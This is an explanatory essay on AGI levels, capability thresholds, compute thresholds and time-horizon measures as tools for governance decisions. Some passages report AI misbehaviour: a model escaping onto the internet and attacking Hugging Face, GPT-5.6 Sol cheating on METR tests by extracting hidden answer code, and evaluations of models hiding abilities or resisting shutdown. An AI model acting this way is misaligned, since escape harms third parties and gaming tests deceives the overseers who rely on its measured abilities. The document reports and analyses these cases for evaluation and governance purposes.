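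If the supplier could send difficult claims to the insurer's staff before the auditor drew the sample, the system might reach 98% without handling the hard ones. The contract should require the auditor to draw the sample from all new claims, before anyone decides which ones the system will handle.

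## Do AGI levels give governance decisions false precision?

Microsoft and OpenAI could renegotiate their AGI terms when the terms no longer suited them. A regulator that writes an AGI level into a rule, or a board that writes one into its risk policy, may find it harder to change course, because other people will already have acted on it. Critics think such decisions suffer from false precision, which means stating a result more exactly than the evidence behind it allows. Their argument has four premises:

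- People disagree about what AGI is.
- The tests behind a level are noisy, so the same system can get different results.
- Nobody can see the disagreement or the noise by looking at the level.
- Decision-makers treat the level as a finding anyway.

The AGI claims of September 2026 make the disagreement hard to deny, and it extends to people who have built scales. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the AGI Score, said in February that the idea of AI reaching human level had become "meaningless", according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). He expects AI that is extremely weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands, and wants businesses to ask whether it is good for what they are trying to do. The other three premises need more checking.

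### How often does a cut-off give the wrong answer?

Suppose a regulator requires an outside audit of every AI system that scores 60 or more out of 100. One system's true score, the average it would get over endless repeats of the test, is 62. The test has a standard error of 4, which means that about two-thirds of results fall within 4 points of the true score. The cut-off is half a standard error below the truth:

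(60 − 62) / 4 = −0.5

If the errors are normally distributed, there is a 31% chance that the result falls below that point and a system that should be audited is not.

| True score | Chance of a result below 60 |
|---|---|
| 60 | 50% |
| 62 | 31% |
| 64 | 16% |
| 68 | 2% |
| 72 | 0.1% |

So noise in a system's score matters mainly when the score is near a cut-off, and the level doesn't show whether it is. Systems that score 61 and 79 might get the same level, while one that scores 59 gets a lower level.

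More testing reduces this kind of error. The average of four independent tests has a standard error of 2, which cuts the chance of a wrong result for the system at 62 from 31% to 16%. With 16 tests, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the harness lowers every result by the same amount, the average will stay too low by that amount however many tests are run. Repeating the tests would not have reconciled Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

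If missing a dangerous system is the worse mistake, the regulator could also allow a margin by ordering an audit at 53.4 instead of 60. A system whose true score is 60 would then escape an audit only 5% of the time, but one whose true score is 55 would be audited about two times in three. The regulator would still make mistakes, but it could choose which kind to make more often.

Averaging levels adds an error that more testing cannot fix. Suppose system A is at level 2 for memory and level 5 for reasoning, and system B is at level 3 for both. A's average is 3.5 and B's is 3, so A seems to be ahead. But the scale is ordinal, so its five levels could just as well be numbered 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. A's average would then be 4.5 and B's would be 5, which reverses the ranking without any new information about either system.

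### What could "80% of the way to AGI" mean?

Percentages given in interviews are a more extreme case, because they aren't based on a published test. In spring 2026, Kantrowitz asked Brockman in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* whether he agreed with Jensen Huang that AGI had been achieved. Brockman said he was "basically like 70-80% there" by his own definition, and that where to draw the line was more a matter of vibe than of science.

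In May he put the figure at 80% while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Lopatto's (2026) coverage of the trial. Mark Chen also estimated 80% in late August. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI Says It Will Achieve AGI by Year-End") objects that nobody outside the company can check what the 80% is a percentage of. It could be a percentage of several things.

| 80% of what? | What would follow | The difficulty |
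|---|---|---|
| The tasks on some list | AI can do four tasks in five | OpenAI hasn't published a list, and the last fifth may be the hardest |
| The time from OpenAI's founding to AGI | AGI would arrive around spring 2029 | Altman expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026 |
| The breakthroughs required | One in five is still to come | Somebody would have to know how many remain |
| Full marks on a test | The figure could be set beside GPT-5's 57% on the AGI Score | Neither executive named a test |

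The date in the second row assumes steady progress. OpenAI was almost eleven years old in August 2026, and if it had come 80% of the way to AGI by then, the rest would take more than two and a half years. As for breakthroughs, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026) reports that Altman told Forbes OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, then said a few days later that he had meant this spiritually and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". He gave no number of breakthroughs there from which to calculate a percentage.

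Brockman has described two kinds of gap. He told Kantrowitz that AI still struggled with some very basic tasks that people can do. In court, he said that the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world", and that society was still working out how to integrate them, according to *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026). The first gap is technical, but the second is partly about organisational readiness, and a better model wouldn't necessarily close it.

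The figures don't make sense as a series either. Brockman's estimate was 70–80% in spring and 80% in May, Chen's was 80% in late August, and within days Brockman thought AGI had arrived. That would mean almost no progress over the summer and then a sudden jump of 20 points. Much more likely, the two men had different things in mind.

In fairness, Brockman gave Kantrowitz a range and said how uncertain it was, but caveats like these easily get lost. TMTPost calls Chen's figure an estimate in the body of its article, but its one-line summary reports OpenAI executives as saying that they have completed 80% of the process. TMTPost also proposes a sensible test, which is whether OpenAI can point to an internal system by the end of 2026 that clearly outperforms people on a broad, independently sampled set of economically valuable tasks. If it can't, TMTPost would treat the 80% as marketing. That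 test would add some of the detail missing from the Charter's definition, although somebody would still have to choose the people in the comparison.

### Grading the definitions instead of the systems

Aguilera Briones approaches the problem from the other end, with a framework called DAF-AGI that grades definitions of AGI and not AI systems. The purpose is to find out whether a definition could support a public verdict that independent people would accept. Each one gets a mark of low, partial or high on five criteria:

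- **Operationalisability:** whether the definition leads to an agreed test.
- **Generality:** whether it requires breadth across different fields, fixed before anyone sees how a system performs.
- **Autonomy:** whether it makes clear if a system must set its own goals or may wait for prompts. Either answer earns a high mark, and silence earns a low one.
- **Comparison:** whether it specifies the people or the standard that a system must match.
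- **Stability:** whether the same rule gives comparable results over time.

| Definition | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| AGI Score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
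| Chollet's skill acquisition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The framework also includes an audit of who controls the definition, covering who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition and can revise it internally. It could gain from announcing AGI, which may attract investors, or from denying it, which may postpone regulation. The Charter names no certifier and provides no appeal. Aguilera Briones concludes only that these facts matter if a government wants to adopt the definition, not that the definition is wrong or that OpenAI acted in bad faith.

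DAF-AGI has no total score, since adding up the marks would hide the disagreements that the framework is meant to expose. Aguilera Briones limits the scale to three marks because a finer one would invite false precision.

Aguilera Briones tested the framework on the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only the performance-based definition in the table's first row, which had the worst marks, could certify these systems as AGI, and only for someone who accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The Charter's definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Levels of AGI had rated the systems Emerging, and neither the AGI Score nor Chollet's approach certified them.

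That result is less striking than it sounds. Aguilera Briones composed both the claim and the performance-based definition from arguments common at the time, chose the other definitions, and did all the scoring alone. The claim relies on success at selected tasks, and only one of the definitions treats that as sufficient, so the setup nearly guaranteed the outcome. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same scores. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the study isn't evidence for or against Astra being AGI. The audit questions are more durable, and any board could put them to a supplier who quotes a level.

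### Whose values are in the scale?

A broader criticism is that measuring AGI involves value judgments. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that intelligence is like health or well-being, because defining it requires deciding which abilities are desirable. The Charter's definition, for instance, counts only economically valuable work, so being excellent at selling advertisements might count far more toward AGI than being excellent at keeping a lonely person company.

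They also think the term's vagueness benefits those who use it. Developers decide the details of what they build, so they can pursue their own goals and call the result AGI while outsiders assume the system has achieved something else. Because people attach large hopes and fears to AGI, companies and others can invoke it to ask for more power and resources. TMTPost similarly argues that by making AGI claims, companies tell investors that today's spending is a down payment on a general-purpose machine, not just on a better chatbot.

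This position paper supports its case with examples and earlier research, and doesn't count how often such things happen. A definition can also reflect somebody's values and still be useful for measurement. Choosing a poverty line involves a judgement about what people need, and governments disagree about where to draw it. But once a government has published its line, two statisticians with the same data will count the same number of poor households.

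Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept part of this. They don't think an idea is a problem just because it is contested, and cite privacy and fairness as examples. They also allow that Levels of AGI may avoid some of the difficulties by separating the disagreements about AGI and tying its standards to particular risks. But they still reject the search for a better definition. They argue that researchers would keep pursuing one unifying goal when they should have many specific ones, and that the term encourages hype however carefully anyone defines it.

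Their argument is stronger against AGI as a research goal than against every scale that uses the term. It mainly gives a government or a board a reason not to let the supplier choose what counts.

### What happened with older scales?

Companies have long used rough scales to judge risk, such as the risk matrix, a grid that rates hazards by likelihood and potential damage. In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, according to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009). One reason is that very different risks can get the same rating.

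A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. A simple one might split probability at 50% and losses at $500,000. A hazard is rated low if it is below both cutoffs, high if it is above both, and medium otherwise.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Average cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm damage | 10% | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
| Fraud | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |

The fraud costs more than twice as much on average but gets the lower rating. Mistakes like this are common when the more likely hazards are less damaging, as they often are in practice. A random ranking can then be better than the matrix (Eight to Late, 2009).

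The kind of error Cox found in risk matrices can also arise in AGI scales like Google DeepMind's grid, because they too cut measurements into bands and then combine them. His numbers don't apply to AGI scales, which don't multiply a probability by a loss. Jagged AI systems, which score high on one measure and low on another, resemble the hazards for which risk matrices are least reliable.

People also read the labels differently. Eight to Late cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people differed widely in how they understood verbal descriptions, even when they had guidelines on what the words meant. AGI scales are vulnerable to this because "Competent" means at least the median skilled adult to Google DeepMind's researchers, but supervised work in one domain to Forrester. Raters may not use the whole scale either. Eight to Late reports an analysis by Douglas Hubbard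 in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4, so most decisions depended on the one-point difference between them.

The driving automation levels have not prevented confusion about what cars can do. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers on the names of five level 2 systems, all of which require the driver to keep watching the road. Among those asked about Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other system. The survey shows that brand names affect what people think a system can do, and many of the drivers may never have heard of the levels. But it suggests that a careful technical definition does little to prevent misunderstanding among people who know only a product's name, and "AGI" is a far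 more suggestive name than "level 2".

### Do decision-makers take levels at face value?

The critics' last premise has the least evidence behind it, though other fields offer some support. At BP, a level 3 rating alarmed managers even though it was easy to raise. Aguilera Briones cites research on public rankings, which found that ranked institutions reorganised themselves around the measure. A national index of AI readiness could have the same effect. A government that wanted a better position would spend money on whatever the index counted, even if its country needed something else.

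People with real decisions to make have mostly avoided the concept of AGI itself. OpenAI based Astra's safeguards on a cybersecurity threshold, not on its five levels, and its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on AGI. Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of violating its mission of making AGI benefit humanity, yet AGI was not discussed directly at the trial, according to The Information. The judge reassured the jury that "this isn't a technical case".

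The charge of false precision is therefore best read as a warning about what would happen if decision-makers relied on AGI levels, more than a description of what they do now. The warning is still useful, because the people most tempted to rely on a level are those who have no time to check what it is based on.

### The case for rough levels

Defenders of levels can also use noise as an argument for them. If a test has a standard error of 4 points, reporting a score of 62% implies accuracy that the test doesn't have, whereas reporting "level 4" implies much less accuracy than the percentage does. The table shows how often a result would land in the wrong category if true scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100.

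| How the result is reported | Wrong category |
|---|---|
| Five levels, each 20 points wide | 13% |
| Ten levels, each 10 points wide | 29% |
| Whole percentages | 90% |

By this measure, the rough scale is less misleading than a percentage. Being one level out does matter more than being one percentage point out, particularly if the level triggers an audit. But most readers of "57%" or "80%" have no idea how large the error might be, while a scale with five steps at least looks approximate. Cox also asked what could be salvaged from risk matrices, and proposed as a minimum that everything in the top category should be riskier than everything in the bottom one. An AGI scale might well meet the equivalent standard, since few people would have trouble separating Astra from a 2023 chatbot, even if they couldn't agree on the level of either.

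Shared terms are also useful. Aguilera Briones considers the objection that a common definition is a public good because it lets countries recognise each other's audits and compare results, and spares small states the cost of writing standards they can't afford to maintain. Aguilera Briones supports shared standards provided that a country can examine the definition, dispute it and refuse later changes. An imperfect scale that everyone can look up may therefore be better than many private ones.

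Perhaps the best argument for levels is that boards don't decide more carefully without them. A board with no scale will probably rely on whoever in the room sounds most confident, or on a demonstration the supplier has rehearsed. Brockman's "vibe" is an example of judgement without a scale to constrain it. A claim that "AGI has arrived" gives directors nothing specific to question, but if a supplier claims that its system is Expert by Google DeepMind's definition, they can at least ask which tasks it was tested on and which skilled adults make up the 90% it outperformed.

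For these reasons, levels can be better than bare percentages or impressions, but there are other options. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for using ranges and probability distributions in risk assessment, so that the uncertainty stays visible throughout the analysis. The regulator in the example could report the score as 62, with a likely range of 54 to 70. That is more informative than a level and less misleading than a decimal, but the range covers only random error. It wouldn't show that a different harness gives a different score, or that half the experts reject the definition.

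### When is a level good enough?

Which faults are acceptable in an AGI level depends on what the level is for. Aguilera Briones designed DAF-AGI for public verdicts, and points out that a definition could instead help people communicate, forecast, or act early against a risk.

The defenders of AGI levels are right that they are useful for communication. A minister and a laboratory can use "level 3" as shorthand in a meeting, and if they mean different things by it, they can sort that out by talking. Levels can also work for early warning despite many mistakes, provided that the response requires few resources and is easy to reverse. For example, a regulator might ask developers to notify it when they believe a system has reached level 4, and then send its own staff to test the system, in which case a false alarm would waste a few days.

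The critics are right about decisions that follow automatically from the level and are hard to undo, such as a ban, a licence or a large payment. Near the cut-off, the outcome may depend on which day somebody ran the test. The developer also has an incentive to rerun the test until it gets the result it wants. If the system at 62 could take the test three times and submit its lowest score, its chance of scoring below 60 would rise from 31% to 67%.

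If a rule must use AGI levels for governance decisions, its writers can reduce the harm from false precision by specifying the details of the test in advance, as they would have to in a contract. They can also treat results near the cut-off as undecided and require more evidence. These steps would not settle whether the scale measures general intelligence, but a developer and a regulator who disagreed about a result would at least be discussing the same test.

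## Do thresholds for specific capabilities work better?

The main alternative to a general level is a capability threshold, which is a stated level of one ability that triggers a stated action. A laboratory can plan to cut a model off from the internet once the model can break into well-protected computers, without first judging how intelligent it is. Leading laboratories already write their safety rules this way, even Google DeepMind, whose researchers wrote "Levels of AGI".

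### What the laboratories' thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, 2025) also tie actions to particular abilities. The table gives one threshold from each.

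| Company | Threshold | How the company tests for it | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Internal tests and expert assessments | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Anthropic | Replacing all its researchers at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Estimates of how fast its models are improving, and why | Outside review of any heavily redacted risk report; a delay in some circumstances |
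| Google DeepMind | Giving enough help with major cyberattacks to add to the expected amount of severe harm | "Early warning" tests, with an alert line below the threshold | A response plan, and a written safety case before release |

Google DeepMind's alert line is a sensible way to handle noisy tests, because it gives the company time to act before a model reaches the threshold. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert line for cybersecurity but not the threshold, so the company tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

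### What happened when a model crossed one

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold has had the clearest effect so far. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, isolated the model's test environments, and began to monitor its actions whenever it worked as an agent. OpenAI took these steps before it confirmed the rating on September 1, and it released the model with extra safeguards two days later.

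These steps took substantial computing power and delayed training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. An AGI level such as "Expert AGI" could hardly have led to such specific steps, because it doesn't identify which network connection engineers should close.

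The threshold wasn't OpenAI's only reason for slowing down. In July, one of its models had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI cited that incident too. The incident also showed that the threshold is open to interpretation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if such an attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain much better how the threshold worked. Another view in the same article was that a model might have to find a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. The written definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems, and "many" causes the same problem as "most" did in Google DeepMind's grid.

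### Is "twice as fast" easy to measure?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number that has been hard to apply. The policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must plausibly result from automation, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

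Suppose a company normally gains a factor of 3 each year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better methods, for a total factor of 9. Anthropic explains that doubling this rate means making two years' progress in one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. It doesn't mean doubling researchers' productivity.

AI progress speeds up much less than researchers do. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. In its simple model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four times as fast to double it. Because ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, Cotra concludes that doubling AI progress today may take about ten times as much labour, although she calls this very uncertain.

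Anthropic had to clarify in April 2026 which kind of doubling it meant. In July it decided that progress at the usual speed wouldn't count, even if progress would have slowed down without AI. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

By November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it had already done so. She works at METR, which estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, though she didn't take part in that project. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around METR's estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. In Anthropic's example, that means a factor of between 17 and 729 a year. The threshold of 2 lies well inside the range, so a threshold for one specific ability has the same cut-off problem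 as a general score.

### Who decides, and who rewrites the rules?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders makes recommendations. Both companies lose money if a threshold delays a product, so outside checks matter. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside bodies had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but OpenAI's safety document for the model listed no outside tests for self-improvement.

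Outside checks exist, but the companies limit what evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, so outsiders can read the conclusion but can't check most of the reasoning. In November OpenAI went further than it had before and invited METR and three other organisations to work on site, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is useful, but they don't make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

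The companies also change their own rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk in April 2025 and began to study whether models could hide their abilities or resist being shut down. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk. In a more contentious change, Fortune (2025) reported, the new rules allowed it to release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

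Anthropic made a comparable change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first policy, from 2023, the company would pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version makes delays depend largely on competitors. For example, Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has that lead. The company argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

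Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which means changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. But it also made its first cybersecurity threshold less precise. The February version described a system that makes major attacks at least ten times cheaper, while the September version refers only to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

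Not every revision weakened a policy. Anthropic split its research threshold into two in March 2025, which let it distinguish a model that can do entry-level research from one that greatly speeds up progress. It had also found that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks. But all three companies now depend more on written arguments and less on fixed pass marks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, likewise calls for a structured safety argument before certain major training runs continue. An argument can take account of evidence that nobody foresaw, but as Anthropic acknowledges in its policy, developers may differ greatly on what makes a good one. That brings back some of the disagreement that specific thresholds were supposed to remove.

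### Measuring computing power instead

The European Union chose a threshold that leaves much less room for interpretation. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

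Engineers can estimate the number of operations before training begins. For a common type of language model, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 10% below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would be just above it. Two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer, but no one can guarantee that they would agree on whether a model is "Competent AGI".

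But training compute is only indirectly related to ability, because methods improve and because ability can change after training. With the standard harness, Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it had more time to think, although OpenAI had used the same amount of compute to train it.

The AI Act allows for some of this. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the computing threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. Computing power therefore works best as a filter for choosing which models to examine. Regulators can then use tests of specific abilities to decide what to do about those models. Companies' own frameworks can supply part of that second step, and OpenAI (2026) explains how its safety practices correspond to the European and Californian rules.

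### How long a task can AI complete?

For a planner, the most informative general measure may be METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each one by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It then fits a curve to the results, since models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ]

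Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%), and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. But METR had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

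Cheating has added another source of uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited the test instead of solving the task, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. It cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's November update to its tasks includes longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly where a computer can check the answer but did worse where success depends on judgement. In one task, models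 had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

The headline figure is normally the horizon at 50% success, but few businesses can accept failure half the time. The horizon at 80% success is much shorter. METR's results for GPT-5, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Huxiu's figures for Astra, mentioned earlier, were 12 hours and 70 minutes.

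Those two points are enough to fit the simplified curve and estimate the horizon at stricter success rates. The values in the last two rows of the table are extrapolated, and nobody has measured them.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 12 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 90% (extrapolated) | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 96% (extrapolated) | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

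The insurance company needs about 96% reliability for claims that nobody checks. On this curve, Astra reaches 96% only on tasks that take a person about three minutes, though a director who reads "12 hours" might expect it to handle a whole day's work. Its headline horizon is five times longer than GPT-5's, but its horizon at 96% has barely changed. A company that relied on the headline figure could conclude that it must reorganise the whole department when it should be automating small steps.

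The comparison between the two models is shaky. Huxiu doesn't name the source of its figures, and its 70 minutes is well below the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR published in May for 80% success, so the figures may come from different tasks. The curve may also have the wrong shape at high success rates, and claims work differs from software work. But even if the exact numbers are wrong, requiring high reliability can shorten the horizon far more than a new model lengthens it. The directors should therefore ask for the horizon at a success rate close to the one they need, or measure it themselves.

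### How much AI research does AI do?

Companies worried about sudden acceleration can track how much AI research is done by AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's coding agents, working without human help, completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

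Success rates also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. A single average for "AI research" would hide that difference. The agents were also expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers used up to $23,000 worth of them in a day.

In September, Anthropic published a different measure, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" is stronger than "completed" but vaguer, and the 26% can't be compared with the earlier percentage for completed work.

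Both companies rated themselves. OpenAI estimated its own agents' success, and Anthropic used ratings from its own models, so Claude models helped judge how much of the work Claude had led. If those ratings are too generous, Anthropic's estimate will be too high. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate as long as the rating method stays the same, because a constant bias can't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. But the bias could change if a new model does the rating.

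Even an accurate figure would measure activity, not progress. OpenAI's own September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with such measures. Cotra calculates that ten times as much research labour might only double the pace.

### Grading the task as well as the system

With both thresholds and time horizons, success on the tested tasks may not carry over to others. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) try to solve this problem by grading what each task demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention, specialist knowledge and understanding other people. Each scale starts at 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, and rises to 5 or more.

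A language model first uses the written scales to rate the demands of thousands of existing test questions. The researchers then run an AI system on the questions and measure how its success falls as each demand rises, which gives a profile of its abilities. Finally, they train a statistical model on these results to predict, from a question's demands alone, whether the system will succeed at a question it hasn't seen.

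Microsoft, where some of the researchers worked, reported about 88% accuracy for predictions about GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This method is closer to what a planner needs than an AGI level, because it predicts results on new tasks and its profile helps explain failures. For example, a system might fail on an insurance claim because the policy requires level 4 legal knowledge, even though the arithmetic is easy.

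The 88% accuracy has to be compared with how often the system succeeds. If the system answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time, so the method improves on that by only eight percentage points. The predictions were also less accurate for benchmarks unlike those used to train the statistical model. An insurer that wants 96% reliability couldn't rely on these predictions to approve individual claims. It could use them to sort old claims by difficulty and choose which to test first, which would cost much less than testing every claim.

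### What if the danger comes from a combination?

Separate thresholds for each ability can miss a system that is moderately good at several. Suppose an attack requires a model to deceive an employee, find a security flaw and then act for hours without help. If the model succeeds at each step 30% of the time, the whole attack works 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If a new version succeeds at each step 60% of the time, the attack works 21.6% of the time, eight times as often. A company that set every threshold at a 70% success rate would get no warning of this increase.

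One remedy is to write thresholds for combinations. Anthropic's policy already has one for systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. Such a threshold works only if somebody thinks of the combination in advance. The best argument for general measures here is that broad improvement across many abilities is a reason to look for combinations nobody has listed. Such improvement would justify more tests, but it wouldn't show which safeguard to add.

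Specific thresholds work better than AGI levels mainly when the ability is narrow, someone has tested it directly, and the response addresses that particular risk. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold came closest to meeting these conditions. Anthropic's research threshold is much broader and has had many of the same problems as a definition of AGI.

### A trigger table for the insurance company

The insurance company can apply the same idea to its own work with a trigger table, which lists in advance what the directors will watch and what they will do in response. Epoch AI's test of models on its own work, which Hong continued in November, is a good template for the first two rows. Each quarter, the insurer would draw 500 recent claims at random and have experienced staff mark the system's decisions.

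| Indicator | Source | Threshold | Action | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled correctly | Company's own test | 460 of 500 | Use AI with a human checker | March 31, 2027 |
| Claims settled correctly | Company's own test | 490 of 500 | Let AI settle small claims unchecked | March 31, 2027 |
| Expected date of reaching 490 | Trend in the company's own tests | Less than four years away | Begin the three-year changeover | June 30, 2027 |
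| Planted errors that checkers catch | Monthly audit | Below 80% | Send fewer claims to AI or add checkers | January 31, 2027 |
| Running cost of the model | Supplier's invoices | Over $1 a claim | Recalculate both pass marks | March 31, 2027 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | METR | Doubled since the last review | Repeat the claims test within a month | March 31, 2027 |
| Cybersecurity rating of the model | Supplier's safety documents | Critical, or not ruled out | Keep it away from payments until the security team has tested the connection | Before every upgrade |

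To allow for noise, the pass marks are set above the earlier break-even figures of 96% without a checker and 88% with one. If the system got 480 of 500 claims right, or exactly 96%, its true rate could plausibly be from about 94% to 97%. At 490, the plausible range is about 96.4% to 98.9%, so even the low end is above break-even. The $1 limit on running costs protects that margin.

The actions also differ in how much evidence they need. A change in METR's figure leads only to another test, which is cheap, so it doesn't matter much if the figure is noisy or comes from software tasks. Letting AI settle claims unchecked could cost the company a lot, so that decision depends on the company's own results. The changeover starts a year earlier than the trend requires in case progress speeds up, but the company would still be late if the pace doubled.

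The table could go wrong in the same ways as the laboratories' policies. A manager who has promised savings might rerun the test until the system passes, or lower the pass mark when it narrowly fails. The directors should allow one scored attempt per quarter on fresh claims, have someone outside the claims department choose the sample, and require a written reason for any change to a threshold. They should also test the system on a few claims from the first phone call to the payment, because it could pass the test in every row and still fail in the handover between steps.
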